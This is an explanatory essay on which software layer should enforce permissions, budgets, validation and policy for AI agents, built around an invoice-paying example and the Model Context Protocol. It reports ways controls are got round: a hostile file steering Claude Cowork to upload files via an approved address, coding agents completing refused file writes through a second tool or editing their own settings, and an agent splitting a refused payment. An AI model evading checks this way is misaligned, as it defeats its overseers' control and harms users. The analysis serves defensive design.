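# Which layer should control an AI agent: dividing safety functions between client, model provider and middleware

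## The layers of an AI agent and the five functions to be divided

An AI agent is a language model working in a loop. It receives a task, chooses a tool such as a mailbox or a database, receives the result, and chooses again until the task is complete. The model produces only text, which other software reads and acts on. This software usually belongs to several parties. The client is the application the user works in, which runs the loop and carries out or forwards the tool calls. The provider is the company that trains or serves the model. A tool server is the service that performs an action, such as a mail or payment system. Some organisations add middleware, also known as a policy layer, which is separate software that applies rules to the agent traffic passing through it. The deploying organisation is the company or public body that puts the agent to work and answers for its use.

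These names describe roles, and one firm may hold several. A provider that sells its own desktop application supplies both the model and the client.

Controlling an AI agent requires five functions: finding out what the user wants, deciding what the agent may access, limiting what it spends, checking what it does and applying the organisation's rules. The client, the model provider and the middleware could each do part of this work, and each has access to different information.

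Take a company whose agent pays supplier invoices. The agent reads the invoices as they arrive by mail, looks them up in the company's accounts and instructs the bank to pay them. It uses models from two providers. The company has set two limits: no payment may exceed 5,000 dollars, and no run of the agent (one task, from request to completion) may spend more than 20 dollars on model use.

### The path of one action

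A bookkeeper uses the client to ask an agent to pay the invoices due this week. The client may run on the company's own machines or in a software vendor's cloud. Either way, it can usually read more than any other layer because it holds the request, the conversation so far, every tool result and, in most set-ups, the credentials for the mailbox and the bank account.

To get the next step, the client sends a request to one of the two providers. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agent security, describes how the application sends the conversation history to the model, searches the model's output for tool calls, and turns them into messages for a tool server. The provider runs the model on its own computers and can read everything in the request, which here will include the text of supplier invoices. It cannot read what the client left out or the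 requests sent to the other provider.

The model returns a proposed payment as structured text, with the name of the payment tool, a supplier's account number and the amount, 3,200 dollars. No money has moved at this point, and the client can forward the proposal, refuse it, show it to the bookkeeper, or return an error to the model and let it try again.

If the client forwards the call, it may pass through middleware between the client and the bank, which the company might run itself or rent from a vendor. This middleware can read the tool's name, the arguments and the identity attached to the call, but it can't read the conversation behind the call unless the client sends that too. Middleware can also sit between the client and the provider, where it can read prompts and model output and add up their cost, but not read the calls to the bank, which take a different route. People call a shared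 checkpoint a gateway whether it serves many tools or many models, so a buyer can't tell from the word alone which traffic the product can read.

How easily middleware can read a tool call depends partly on the message format. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. Its July 2026 revision requires requests sent over the web to carry the method and the tool's name in their headers, the labelled lines before a message's body (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A gateway can therefore authorise a call without opening the body. *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) also lets the developer of a tool server mark single parameters for copying into headers. The rules allow text, integers and true-or-false values but not the general number type, so a payment could be copied as a whole number of cents but not as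 an ordinary decimal. They also warn against marking passwords, keys or personal data, since every intermediary can read a header. A gateway can thus apply the 5,000-dollar limit from headers alone only if the bank tool's developer has marked the payment amount. Otherwise it has to parse the body of each message.

The payment happens at the tool server, where the bank's software checks the call and its credential against the bank's own records, then pays or refuses. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) specifies that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or look into other servers, and that the full history stays with the application. The bank therefore cannot check the mailbox to see whether an invoice for 3,200 dollars exists.

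The result returns along the same path. Middleware can read it, and the client adds it to the conversation and includes it in the next request to a provider, so a model company also receives the bank's reply. Refusals are returned the same way. The MCP specification recommends that clients pass such errors to the model so that it can adjust its arguments and retry, and it lists an out-of-range value as an example. This is convenient when the error is a mistyped date, but an agent whose 6,000-dollar payment has just failed may propose two payments of 3,000 dollars.

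### The five functions

*Intent elicitation* means finding out and recording what the user wants done and within what limits. "Pay the invoices that fall due this week" doesn't specify whether to include a disputed invoice or what to do with one that arrives twice. Some of these questions come up before the run and others during it. MCP uses the word elicitation more narrowly, for a tool server's request for information from the user. Since the July revision, the server answers a call with a notice that it needs input, and the client repeats the call with the user's answer attached. A bank tool could request a missing payment reference or a confirmation this way. This collects only the information the tool needs, which may cover much less than what the bookkeeper meant.

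*Permissions* determine which tools, data and accounts the agent may use, on whose authority, and which actions need approval first. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes a case of coarse permissions, in which users of a tool server for the code-hosting site GitHub gave it blanket access to act on their behalf. Malicious or compromised tools could then read private repositories and publish the contents in public ones. For the invoice agent, a coarse permission would be access to "the bank", and a fine one would be the right to pay suppliers already on file from one account. MCP also lets a tool server enforce permissions by listing only the tools that the caller's credentials permit. If those credentials don't cover payments, the model is never offered the payment tool.

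*Budgets* cap quantities that add up, such as model charges, the number of calls or the total paid out. A budget needs a running total that is stored between requests. The company's 20-dollar limit is a budget because it requires a sum over every model call in the run, at both providers. The 5,000-dollar limit applies to each payment separately, so any layer that can read a payment request can check it. It is not a budget, because forty payments of 4,900 dollars, 196,000 dollars in all, would be within the limit.

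*Validation* checks a proposed action before it takes effect, and the result afterwards. The NSA asks that each call match a schema (a formal description of a message's fields and what each may contain), fall within expected ranges, and fit the context in which the tool will process it. For a payment, that could mean an account number of the right length, an amount in line with the supplier's earlier invoices, and a matching entry in the accounts. MCP also lets a tool server publish a schema for its results, which the server must follow and the client should check, though a reply that matches the schema can still report a payment to the wrong supplier.

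*Central policy* consists of the rules that the deploying organisation applies to all its agents, whichever client, model or tool they use. The 5,000-dollar limit probably belongs here, since a finance department would want it to apply to future agents too. But the functions overlap. Comparing a payment with the limit is validation, and the bank could enforce the same limit through a permission on the account.

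### Writing, deciding and enforcing

Controlling an agent involves writing a rule, deciding whether an action complies with it, and enforcing that decision. Much of the confusion about who controls an agent comes from treating these three jobs as one. Access control specialists call the places where they are done administration, decision and enforcement points. For example, the finance director may set the 5,000-dollar limit, middleware may check whether each payment is within it, and the client, which holds the call, may then send or drop it. Alternatively, the director may enter the limit on the bank's website, leaving the bank to check payments and enforce the result.

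Each function has different requirements. A finance director has the authority to set a payment limit but no means of stopping a payment at two in the morning. Whoever decides whether an action is allowed must be able to read the facts the rule refers to, and a layer can block an action only if the action has to pass through it. If a provider's classifier finds a payment suspicious, the provider can withhold further output, but it cannot withdraw a call that the client has already forwarded.

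Gaire and colleagues call the application the policy enforcement point. It intercepts a request, such as one to delete a file, and holds it until a user or a policy approves. The client therefore enforces a decision made elsewhere. The same distinction applies to any product that "controls" agent spending, which may store the limit, compute the total, or block the next call.

### Deterministic and model-based checks

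A decision can come from a person, ordinary code or a model. A deterministic check is a rule in ordinary code that always gives the same answer to the same request, such as "the amount is at most 5,000 dollars". An auditor can test it before deployment and run it again on last month's payments. But it tests only what the programmer wrote, so if the code reads the amount and ignores the currency, it will always pass a payment of 5,000 pounds.

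A model-based check uses a classifier or a language model, which can interpret meaning but sometimes makes mistakes. It can judge questions that comparing fields cannot settle, such as whether the company ordered what an invoice describes or whether an email announcing a supplier's new bank details looks like fraud. If the check misjudges one invoice in a hundred, a company with 2,000 invoices a month has about twenty wrong decisions to find, some blocking legitimate payments and others letting fraud through. The checking model may also read the same email as the agent, so text written to mislead one can mislead both.

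Gaire and colleagues argue that traditional firewalls cannot inspect the meaning of a tool call, while a model's safety filters cannot detect the consequences of carrying it out. They are right about meaning, but many useful rules can be enforced without interpreting it. Ordinary code can establish that a payment of 6,000 is more than 5,000, whatever the payment is for. But a person or a system has to interpret the bookkeeper's request before code can test anything against it.

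### Roles and consent in the Model Context Protocol

MCP specifies who does some of these jobs. Its current version is dated 28 July 2026, and the Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) sets 30 March 2027 as the target for the next. The protocol has three parties: hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application the user works in. It controls which connections exist, enforces security policies and consent requirements, and handles the user's authorisation decisions.

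In most discussion of agents, "client" means the whole application, but an MCP client is only a connector inside the host, and each connector communicates with exactly one server. If the invoice agent reaches its three services through separate MCP servers, it has one host and three MCP clients, for mail, accounts and the bank. The Model Context Protocol specification itself uses the term inconsistently. Its architecture page makes the host responsible for consent, while its tools page calls for "clients" to prompt the user for confirmation. The NSA also describes the MCP client library as a middleware layer, although the library provides no checkpoint independent of the application.

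According to the Model Context Protocol project's draft overview for the July revision, users must explicitly consent to and understand all data access and operations. Hosts must obtain that consent before they expose user data to a server and before they invoke any tool. But the sentences on consent use "must" in lower case, and the overview gives the word its binding technical sense only in capitals. The tools page uses a capitalised but weaker term, stating that there "SHOULD" always be a human who can deny a tool call. The wording is firmer for tool servers, which "MUST" validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise outputs.

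The overview then states that "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". This is because MCP fixes the form of messages between host and server, and nothing in those messages proves that a person agreed. The metadata required in every request cover the protocol version, the client software and its capabilities. A bank that receives a well-formed payment call cannot tell whether the bookkeeper clicked "yes" or was never asked. MCP sets the rule about consent, the user decides whether to give it, and enforcement depends on the good conduct of whoever built the host.

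The NSA found that some implementations have no way to codify approvals. Even where an approval step exists, a server that the user has already accepted can often change its capabilities or data access without a new request for consent. Users also tend to approve a tool based on its server's description, which, under the specification, implementers should distrust unless they trust the server. These gaps are serious if human approval is the primary and often the only defence, as Gaire and colleagues report from the research literature.

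The invoice agent shows a simpler problem with the consent model. Read literally, the principles would require the bookkeeper to approve every look into the mailbox, and an agent that runs overnight has nobody to ask. A draft extension for file transfers, which the Model Context Protocol project has published for comment, addresses the user's absence. The host gets the user's approval before it sends a file, and when no user is present, "agent policy" determines whether the transfer may go ahead. Since that policy replaces the user's decision, somebody has to write it and choose which layer will hold it.

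## Why the functions end up in different layers

MCP doesn't specify which layer should hold the policy that acts for an absent user. A company can narrow the choice by comparing what information each layer has, which actions it can block, whose authority it carries, and what the firm that runs it gains or loses. A layer that does well on one of these criteria often does badly on another, and the results differ from function to function.

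### Four questions for each layer

A layer's information and its power to block a call both depend on its position on the call's path, but a layer often has one without the other. The bank can refuse a payment without knowing the request behind it, while the provider can read the supplier's emails but cannot block the call to the bank.

Authority is a separate matter. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, distinguish five parties whose authority may affect a tool call: the human user, the organisation that deploys the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents it starts, and the service that executes the call. They trace legitimate authority back to the human, but the deploying organisation can forbid what a user asks for, and it may offer tools that a particular user has no right to use. The bookkeeper's approval therefore can't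 lift the finance director's 5,000-dollar limit. The list doesn't include the model provider as a separate party. The provider can refuse a request under its terms of use, but it has no authority to decide which suppliers a customer may pay unless the customer grants it.

Less evidence exists on commercial interest, and most of it is inferred from who pays whom. A client vendor may lose users if its product keeps interrupting them. A spending cap reduces revenue for a provider that charges by the amount of text processed, though the provider also loses revenue if a customer leaves after an unexpectedly large bill. A middleware vendor gains from moving functions into its checkpoint, whether or not they work best there. The deploying organisation bears the loss when a payment goes wrong, even though it may have built none of the software.

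### Where the questions push each function

*Intent elicitation* stays close to the client because the user is there. Other layers can send a question, but the client has to display it and collect the answer. It is harder to pass the answer on to other layers in a form they can rely on. A client could attach a signed record of the bookkeeper's request to each payment, and the bank could verify the signature. Surapani and colleagues point out that such a signature proves only that the holder of a key delegated authority. It doesn't prove that the person intended this particular payment, since a model chose the steps in between. They argue that more cryptography cannot solve this problem. Either a person has to confirm the consequential actions, or somebody has to prove formally that the action falls within the original instruction, which is hard when the instruction is "pay the invoices that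 fall due this week".

*Permissions* tend to be handled outside the client, because a client that could name its own user could claim to be acting for the finance director. The gateway in *aiAuthZ* (2026) never accepts the client's claim about who the user is. It decides on each call before any side effect occurs and returns a refusal as a protocol error, so the client can't mistake it for a result. By default, however, the gateway only issues a decision, so a client that holds the bank credential itself could ignore a refusal and pay anyway. In an optional mode, the gateway removes this weakness by forwarding permitted calls itself and obtaining the credentials only after it has approved them. Permissions therefore tend to end up in the layer that holds the credentials.

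*Budgets* belong in a layer where all the spending is visible. For the 20-dollar limit, that is the client, or middleware that carries both providers' traffic. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that when one agent hands work to another, it should pass on a credential with a set of rights, a time limit and a budget. The receiver can never get more rights than the sender had. But the credential only states a limit and keeps no running total, so some layer still has to add up the spending.

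Commercial interest may also partly explain which budgets are missing. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with operating systems, mechanism by mechanism, and reports that tokens, the units of text by which providers usually charge, have no budget. The three coding clients tested all come from companies that sell model use. But they set no limit on memory either, and nobody earns money from that, so immaturity explains the gap at least as well.

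*Central policy* is set by the deploying organisation and applies to more agents than any single client or provider covers, which favours enforcing it in a separate layer or in the tool servers. Some of it cannot be enforced at any checkpoint. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, proposes enforcing a rule at run time only if software can observe the relevant facts before the action, the rule is clear-cut, and a later review would come too late. In his example of a purchasing agent, an approved-vendor list and a human approval for purchases above 5,000 euros score high on these criteria. A requirement that supplier rankings be "fair, explainable, and contestable" scores low, and Koch assigns it to the design of the ranking, periodic audits and human review.

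*Validation* appears in every layer because the word covers several different checks. Engineers have long used two tests to decide where a function belongs, and these tests help sort the checks.

### The end-to-end argument

In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) considered functions that a network might perform for the programs using it, such as making sure that data arrive intact. They argued that the network cannot provide a function for an application if only the application, at the ends of the connection, has the knowledge to perform it "completely and correctly". An incomplete version in the network may still improve performance.

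Their main example is a program that copies a file from one computer to another. The disk may return wrong data, the software may make a copying mistake, the processor or memory may have a brief fault, the network may lose or alter a packet, and either machine may crash halfway. A perfectly reliable network would prevent only the packet errors, so the program has to check the whole transfer itself. The receiving computer reads the finished copy back from its own disk, computes a checksum (a short number derived from the contents) and sends it to the sender. The sender declares the transfer complete only if this checksum matches its own.

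Programmers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used a network that checked each packet on every hop between gateways, and they assumed that this made transmission reliable. But one gateway had a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes while copying data inside its own memory, where no check applied. The fault corrupted source files of an operating system, and the owners had to compare them by hand with old printed listings.

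The invoice agent has the same exposure, because a valid credential at the gateway and a well-formed request at the bank do not guarantee a correct payment. Saltzer and colleagues note that a network can discard a second copy of a message, but if the application repeats a request after a timeout, the network receives what looks like a new one. Suppose the bank's reply gets lost and the model proposes the payment of 3,200 dollars again. Middleware then receives two well-formed calls, and it cannot distinguish a retry from a payment for a second invoice of the same amount unless the client sends the invoice number.

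The paper describes the argument as a guideline that requires care in identifying the ends. In a live telephone call, a network should deliver slightly damaged speech at once, since the listener can ask the speaker to repeat. For a recorded message, it should take the time to get the data right. Saltzer and colleagues also warn that a function in a shared lower layer adds overhead even for applications that don't need it, and that the lower layer may do the job less efficiently because it has less information. Designers who build such a layer before they know its applications are tempted to put more into it than necessary. A company choosing a gateway for agents it has not yet built is in much the same position.

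### The reference monitor

The end-to-end argument rests on the assumption that the application can be trusted to do the job properly. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) starts from the opposite assumption. This report for the US Air Force covers computers shared by people with different security clearances, where the threat is a malicious user with legitimate access. Keeping outsiders out of the machine does not protect against such a user, or against an agent that holds a valid bank credential and has just read an email containing malicious instructions.

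Anderson proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. It must be tamper-proof, because it offers no protection if an attacker can alter it. It must always be invoked, a property now called complete mediation. It must also be small enough for analysts to test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

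Anderson showed how demanding this is with a commercial machine of the time. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but suspended that check whenever the operating system acted on the user's behalf. By his rule, any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same standard. The operating system and its supporting software ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. By the same rule, if the invoice agent's client can reach the bank without passing the company's gateway, the whole client becomes part of the company's payment controls.

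Even a monitor that meets all three requirements can fail if its rules are inadequate. *Agenra* (2026) describes a monitor whose core functions have formal proofs, but states that it cannot enforce a rule that nobody wrote. If a trusted directory returns the wrong address, the monitor will follow its lookup rule correctly and approve the wrong recipient.

The two tests conflict, which explains much of the drift. The end-to-end argument favours putting a function in the software that knows most about the task, while Anderson's requirements favour putting it in something small and isolated. A checkpoint able to judge whether the bookkeeper meant this invoice would have to read the mail, the conversation and the accounts. That would make it large and expose it to the same hostile text as the agent.

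### Can the agent be its own endpoint?

Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, use the end-to-end argument to justify control outside the agent. They reason that a function belongs at the endpoint only if the endpoint can perform it completely. They treat the agent as the endpoint for controlling what data leave it. Since an attacker can manipulate the agent, they argue, nobody can rely on it to stop its own leaks. They conclude that control belongs in the network, in small checkpoints that receive their rules centrally.

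This argument is convincing when applied to the model. A prompt can instruct the model not to exceed 5,000 dollars, but a hostile email may cause the model to ignore that instruction. However, the argument treats the agent as a single component, when it consists of a model and the client code that runs it. The client code is also at the endpoint, and it can compare an amount with 5,000 dollars and get the same result whatever the email contains. The argument therefore rules out relying on the model to enforce its own limits, but the client could still enforce them.

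The evidence so far on whether real clients do this well enough is discouraging. Li and colleagues tested three widely used coding clients, and in some runs replaced the model with a script to see what the client would block regardless of the model's behavior. They found that the clients checked file access in individual tools rather than across the whole process, so the agent could use a second tool to complete an action that the first had refused. In all five runs of one client with a real model, the agent wrote a file outside its permitted area through the second tool, in four of them after the first tool had refused. In their most permissive mode, all three clients also let the agent write to its own settings file, although the researchers did not show that the client would then adopt the changes. By Anderson's criteria, these checks were neither always invoked nor clearly tamper-proof.

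Coding agents are especially hard to restrict, though, because their general-purpose command line can do almost anything their other tools can. Two of the clients had stricter modes that added an approval prompt or a barrier enforced by the operating system. An invoice agent with three tools and no command line has far fewer ways around a check, so a payment limit in its client's code could work even though a file restriction in a coding client failed.

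A check can also run on the user's machine but outside the client, as it does in two designs. *Governed MCP* (2026) objects to any safety code that runs in the same process as the agent, and it moves the checks into the operating system's kernel, the protected core through which programs reach the outside world. *Kairos* (2026) puts its monitor on the host machine, where it covers every channel in both directions, whereas a monitor attached to the tool interface detects only the actions that an agent declares. Anderson's requirements call for a check to be separate from whatever the agent can alter, and a network is only one way to separate them.

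The 1984 paper supports Tran and colleagues' conclusion better than the step they rely on. Saltzer and colleagues argue that applications should encrypt their own messages, since only the applications can manage their keys and check who sent what. But they add that a network may also encrypt all traffic, to ensure that a misbehaving user or program doesn't deliberately send out information that should stay inside. They call this a different requirement and hold that neither mechanism can satisfy both. On this reading, an outside checkpoint guards against the application, and the application must still do its own work correctly.

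Tran and colleagues make the stronger claim that central control leaves nothing for others to complete. That may be true of a rule about permitted destinations, but it isn't true of a judgement about purpose, because there their checkpoint depends on context from the agent. They acknowledge that an attacker could manipulate this context to win approval.

### Three kinds of validation

A payment can fail validation because the request is malformed, because the current state of the accounts doesn't allow it, or because it didn't achieve what the bookkeeper wanted. Detecting each kind of failure requires different information, so the checks belong in different layers.

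*Form* covers required fields, data types and fixed ranges. Any layer that can read the call can check its form, including the provider, which can do so before the proposal leaves its computers. Repeating the check in several layers does little harm because it takes little time. *Governed MCP* reports about 11 microseconds for all its ordinary checks and the audit record, against 358 milliseconds for a single judgement by a language model, roughly 30,000 times as long. The tool server's check still matters most because the server's developer decides what the tool accepts.

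*Permissibility in the current state* depends on facts that change, such as whether the supplier is still on the approved list, whether somebody has already paid the invoice, and whether the balance covers it. The layer that keeps the record can check each fact most reliably: the bank for the balance, the accounting system for open invoices, and middleware for any total that it maintains. Other layers work from copies that may be out of date. Two agents could also both find the same invoice unpaid and both pay it. The check is safest in the service that performs the action, which can check and act in one step, but the bank that moves the money has no record of the invoices.

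Monitors can partly close this gap. *Kairos* holds an action's effects in a staging area and validates them just before they become final. If it refuses one, it must tell the agent, so that the agent doesn't carry on as though a refused payment had gone through. *Agenra* deducts an approved call from the quota even when its outcome is unknown, and never restores the amount. A payment that fails at the bank would therefore use up part of the day's allowance, which is inconvenient but safer than undercounting.

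*Whether the result is what was wanted* is the hardest to establish. Saltzer and colleagues describe how the ARPANET, the research network that preceded the internet, returned an acknowledgement for every message it delivered. Applications had little use for it, because they needed confirmation that the receiving program had acted on the message, and only that program could send it. In the invoice example, a gateway can confirm that it forwarded the call, and the bank can confirm that it transferred 3,200 dollars to a certain account. The client can also compare the transfer with the invoice and the request. But if the invoice was a convincing forgery, all of these checks pass. The ends of this transaction are people, and they may still catch the mistake. The bookkeeper may recognise it, the real supplier may complain that no money has arrived, or it may show up in a monthly reconciliation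 of the accounts.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) makes a similar division based on when a system can first verify a safety claim: from instructions and rules before it has observed anything, from current sensor data, or continuously while it acts. Continuous checking suits a machine that can correct itself mid-movement, but a bank transfer can't be corrected partway through, so its result is checked afterwards. That check can only start a repair.

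### A leak through an approved address

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, describes a failure in Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work. Where the repair had to go depended on the information available to each layer. Cowork ran inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system and files, which could reach only one folder chosen by the user and a list of approved network addresses. The list included Anthropic's servers because Cowork can't work without them.

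An outside party reported a way past the filter on the agent's outgoing traffic. Hidden instructions in a malicious file in the user's folder led the agent to upload other files from the folder to the attacker's account on Anthropic's servers. The filter allowed the upload because those servers were on its list of permitted destinations. Anthropic had thought of the list as a set of places the agent could contact, but now regards each entry as permission to use every function available at that address, which in this case included uploading files to anyone's account.

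Anthropic fixed this by adding a second filter inside the virtual machine, which lets a request through to the company's servers only if it carries the session credential issued to that machine. The servers could have blocked the upload but had no way to identify it as an attack, because the attacker's account credential was valid and a request from Cowork looks the same as one from any other customer's software. Labelling genuine Cowork requests would not have helped, because the servers must also accept unlabelled requests from ordinary customers. Only a filter inside the virtual machine could detect that a request from this user's computer was using somebody else's account.

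In this case, Anthropic supplied the model, the client, the virtual machine and the servers, so a dispute between companies over authority or revenue can't explain which layer was repaired. The layers still weren't interchangeable, and the information available at each one can explain why the repair was made where it was.

The new location also has drawbacks under Anderson's test. Anthropic notes that if an agent gained full control inside the virtual machine, only controls enforced outside the machine's own operating system would survive. The repair put the filter inside the machine, where it can identify where a request came from but is presumably easier to tamper with. The filter is also another custom component, and Anthropic reports that its own custom filter was the part that failed, while the widely used isolation software around it held.

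Isolating the agent in a virtual machine also kept out the security software that companies run on their employees' computers. That software could detect that the virtual machine was running but could not inspect it. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

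## The case for control in the client

Supporters of control in the client point out that the client deals with the user directly, can read the files the agent is working on, and can stop an action before it leaves the machine. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company using this approach with its own coding agent, Codex. The agent works within fixed technical limits, takes routine actions without prompting the user, and waits for review before taking riskier ones.

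Anthropic argues in its account of agent containment that training and classifiers only influence a model's tendencies, so its environment has to limit what it can do. On a person's own computer, that environment is mostly the client and the operating system. Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are coding agents with detailed public documentation. Both can also connect to MCP servers, so the invoice agent could run in either.

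### Finding out what the user wants

A clarifying question is the simplest way to settle what the bookkeeper's request leaves open, such as whether to pay a disputed invoice. Claude Code gives the model a tool for this called AskUserQuestion, and according to Anthropic's permissions documentation, an extension that automatically approves other calls can't skip this prompt. But the model chooses when to use the tool, so the bookkeeper gets a question only if the model detects that something is unclear.

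The client can also ask the user to approve a plan. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent can look things up, but automatic approvals don't apply to changes until the user approves the plan. Codex offers a read-only mode for the same purpose. The invoice agent could read the mail and the accounts, then propose to pay eleven invoices totalling 38,400 dollars and leave out the disputed one. The bookkeeper can judge that list far more easily than eleven separate tool calls.

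An approved plan is only text in the conversation, while the client's permission rules come from settings files and earlier approvals. If a hostile email later causes the agent to add a payment that wasn't in the plan, the client will check that payment against its permission rules, not the plan. A company therefore still needs a rule for individual payments.

During the run, the bank's tool server may also request information from the bookkeeper through the client. The Model Context Protocol makes support for such requests optional, so a bank can't count on it. Codex has a setting that automatically rejects these requests while leaving other prompts in place. The client's configuration therefore determines whether the bank's request reaches the bookkeeper.

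Finally, the client can ask the user to approve a single action. Claude Code lets the user attach a comment to the answer. If the user selects "No", the model receives the comment as the reason for the refusal and carries on with the task. If the user selects "Yes", the client runs the action first and delivers the comment with the result. So if a bookkeeper approves a payment with the note "but only the undisputed half", the full amount is paid before the model reads the note.

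### What remains of the user's wishes

These exchanges leave several records, and none is a complete account of what the user wanted. The conversation comes closest, and Claude Code keeps a history of each session on the user's machine. But the conversation is a long text in which later remarks may override earlier ones, so ordinary code can't check a payment against it.

Standing approvals are easier to enforce in the client. When a user answers "Yes, and don't ask again" to a shell command, Claude Code writes an allow rule to a local settings file and, in most set-ups, applies it to future sessions anywhere in the same project. Its permission to modify files lasts only until the session ends. In Codex, users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the session. A saved rule records what the agent may do, but not why. If a bookkeeper permanently approves a command that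 exports this month's invoices, the rule remains after the task is over.

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex can export a record of each tool decision, including whether the approval came from the user or from the configuration. This export is off by default, and when a company turns it on, Codex still removes the text of the user's prompts unless the company opts to keep it. OpenAI advises keeping that text only where policy explicitly permits it, because prompts can contain source code and sensitive data.

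For its own staff, the company uses a published configuration that differs from the default by keeping the prompts. Its security team uses them to work out whether an unusual action was expected, a harmless mistake or a real incident. With the default settings, an auditor who asks in March why the agent paid an invoice in October may learn that a user approved the call, but not what the user had asked for. A company that needs this information has to choose beforehand to store the prompts.

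### Permission rules and sandboxes

Claude Code's permission rules can deny a tool call, ask the user to confirm it, or allow it without a prompt. The client checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, even if a later rule is more specific. An administrator who denies every tool on the bank's server therefore blocks the balance enquiry too, even if another rule allows it. To permit only enquiries, the administrator should deny the payment tool by name. Claude Code then removes that tool from the model's context.

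When several rules match a shell command, Codex also applies the most restrictive one. According to OpenAI's rules documentation, "forbidden" overrides "prompt", which overrides "allow". In both products, ordinary code in the client enforces these rules.

The 5,000-dollar limit is harder to express. Claude Code's rules can compare some inputs with an exact value or a text pattern, but they can't test whether one number is greater than another. The company would need a hook, which is a script that the client runs before a tool call. Claude Code hooks can refuse the call or force a prompt, so a short script could reject an amount of 6,000 dollars and ask the bookkeeper about any supplier not yet on file. The company would have to write, test and maintain that script.

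Rules that match the text of a command can also fail because the same command can be written in many ways. A Claude Code rule against commands beginning with "git push", which sends code to a shared repository, won't match "git -C . push", which does the same thing. Anthropic warns that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program" and recommends adding a sandbox, in which the operating system limits what a process and any programs it starts can read, write or contact.

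Both products use the operating system's sandboxing tools, Seatbelt on Apple computers and bubblewrap on Linux. By default, Codex gives commands no network access and lets them write only to the current working folder and temporary directories. Within those locations, it keeps its own configuration folder read-only. This addresses one of the weaknesses Li and colleagues found, which was that coding clients in their most permissive modes let agents change the client's settings.

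A sandbox would be less useful for the invoice agent. In Claude Code, it covers shell commands and the programs they start, but not calls to MCP tools, so it doesn't cover a payment made through the bank's server. Codex always asks for approval before calling a tool labelled destructive, but the tool's developer has to apply that label. The main client-side controls on payments are therefore the permission rules, the hook and the bookkeeper's approval.

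### Rules written by an administrator

A company that relies on these controls must stop employees from switching them off. Claude Code has managed settings, which an administrator writes and the client enforces. With few exceptions, they override all other settings, including options the user types when starting the program. But according to Anthropic's settings documentation, the client normally combines lists of rules from different files, so an employee can still add allow rules for anything the company hasn't restricted. A separate setting makes the client ignore all permission rules except the administrator's.

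Managed settings also close a gap in personal set-ups. Without them or a business login, a user-installed extension can approve a call even if one of the user's own deny rules forbids it. Such a rule is a weak control on an unmanaged machine, judged by Anderson's requirement that a monitor be tamper-proof.

In Codex, administrators can set managed defaults, which users can change during a session, and requirements, which users can't change. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* describes requirements that block the mode without a sandbox, restrict the agent to approved MCP servers, and add command rules. An administrator's command rule can only forbid a command or require a prompt, so a company can't accidentally loosen the controls by adding one.

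Enforcement depends partly on how the requirements reach the machine. Codex can fetch them from OpenAI's service and store a signed copy. If it has no valid copy and the download fails, it continues without those requirements. This keeps developers working during an outage, but an agent might run without the restriction the company considers most important. Administrators can also install a requirements file on each machine, and that file doesn't depend on the download.

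The order in which a client loads its settings can matter as much as their content. Claude Code asks users whether they trust a folder before it works there. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of vulnerabilities in which code ran before the user had answered. In the most direct case, a developer copied someone else's project to review it, and the project's settings file contained a hook, the mechanism that lets a company add its own checks. Claude Code read the file at startup and ran the attacker's hook before asking about trust.

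Anthropic fixed this by postponing reading and running a project's configuration until the user trusts the project. According to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*, Codex also loads a project's configuration only after the user has trusted the project. Claude Code now holds back a project's allow rules until the user trusts it, but applies its deny and ask rules immediately because they can only restrict the agent.

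Claude Code never shows the trust question in a non-interactive run, so Anthropic advises users to decide beforehand which of the project's settings and hooks may take effect. An invoice agent that starts at midnight would run non-interactively, so the company would have to make these decisions when it sets up the job.

### Users who approve without reading

Client-side control often relies on user approval, and a user who sees many prompts may stop reading them. Claude Code originally let the agent read files freely but required approval for every file change, shell command and network connection. Anthropic reports that approval fatigue appeared within weeks and that users approved about 93% of the prompts.

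That approval rate doesn't show how often people should have refused, because a careful reader would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that an automatic, model-based reviewer at OpenAI approved 99.1% of the requests it received in internal use, and boredom can't explain a model's high approval rate. Anthropic also says that users pay less attention to each prompt as the number of prompts grows, which is plausible, but the approval rate alone can't establish it.

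Better evidence comes from what users do to avoid prompts. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets almost any program run outside the sandbox. One configuration file permanently allowed a command that starts a second copy of Codex without a sandbox or approvals. Other users switch to the unrestricted mode. In these cases, too many prompts left users less protected than a few well-chosen ones would have.

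One remedy is to ask users for permission less often. Anthropic reduced Claude Code's permission prompts by 84% by putting its shell commands in a sandbox, where they run largely without interruption. That figure doesn't measure harm or whether users read the remaining prompts more carefully. The invoice agent would benefit less, since most of its risky actions are tool calls outside the sandbox.

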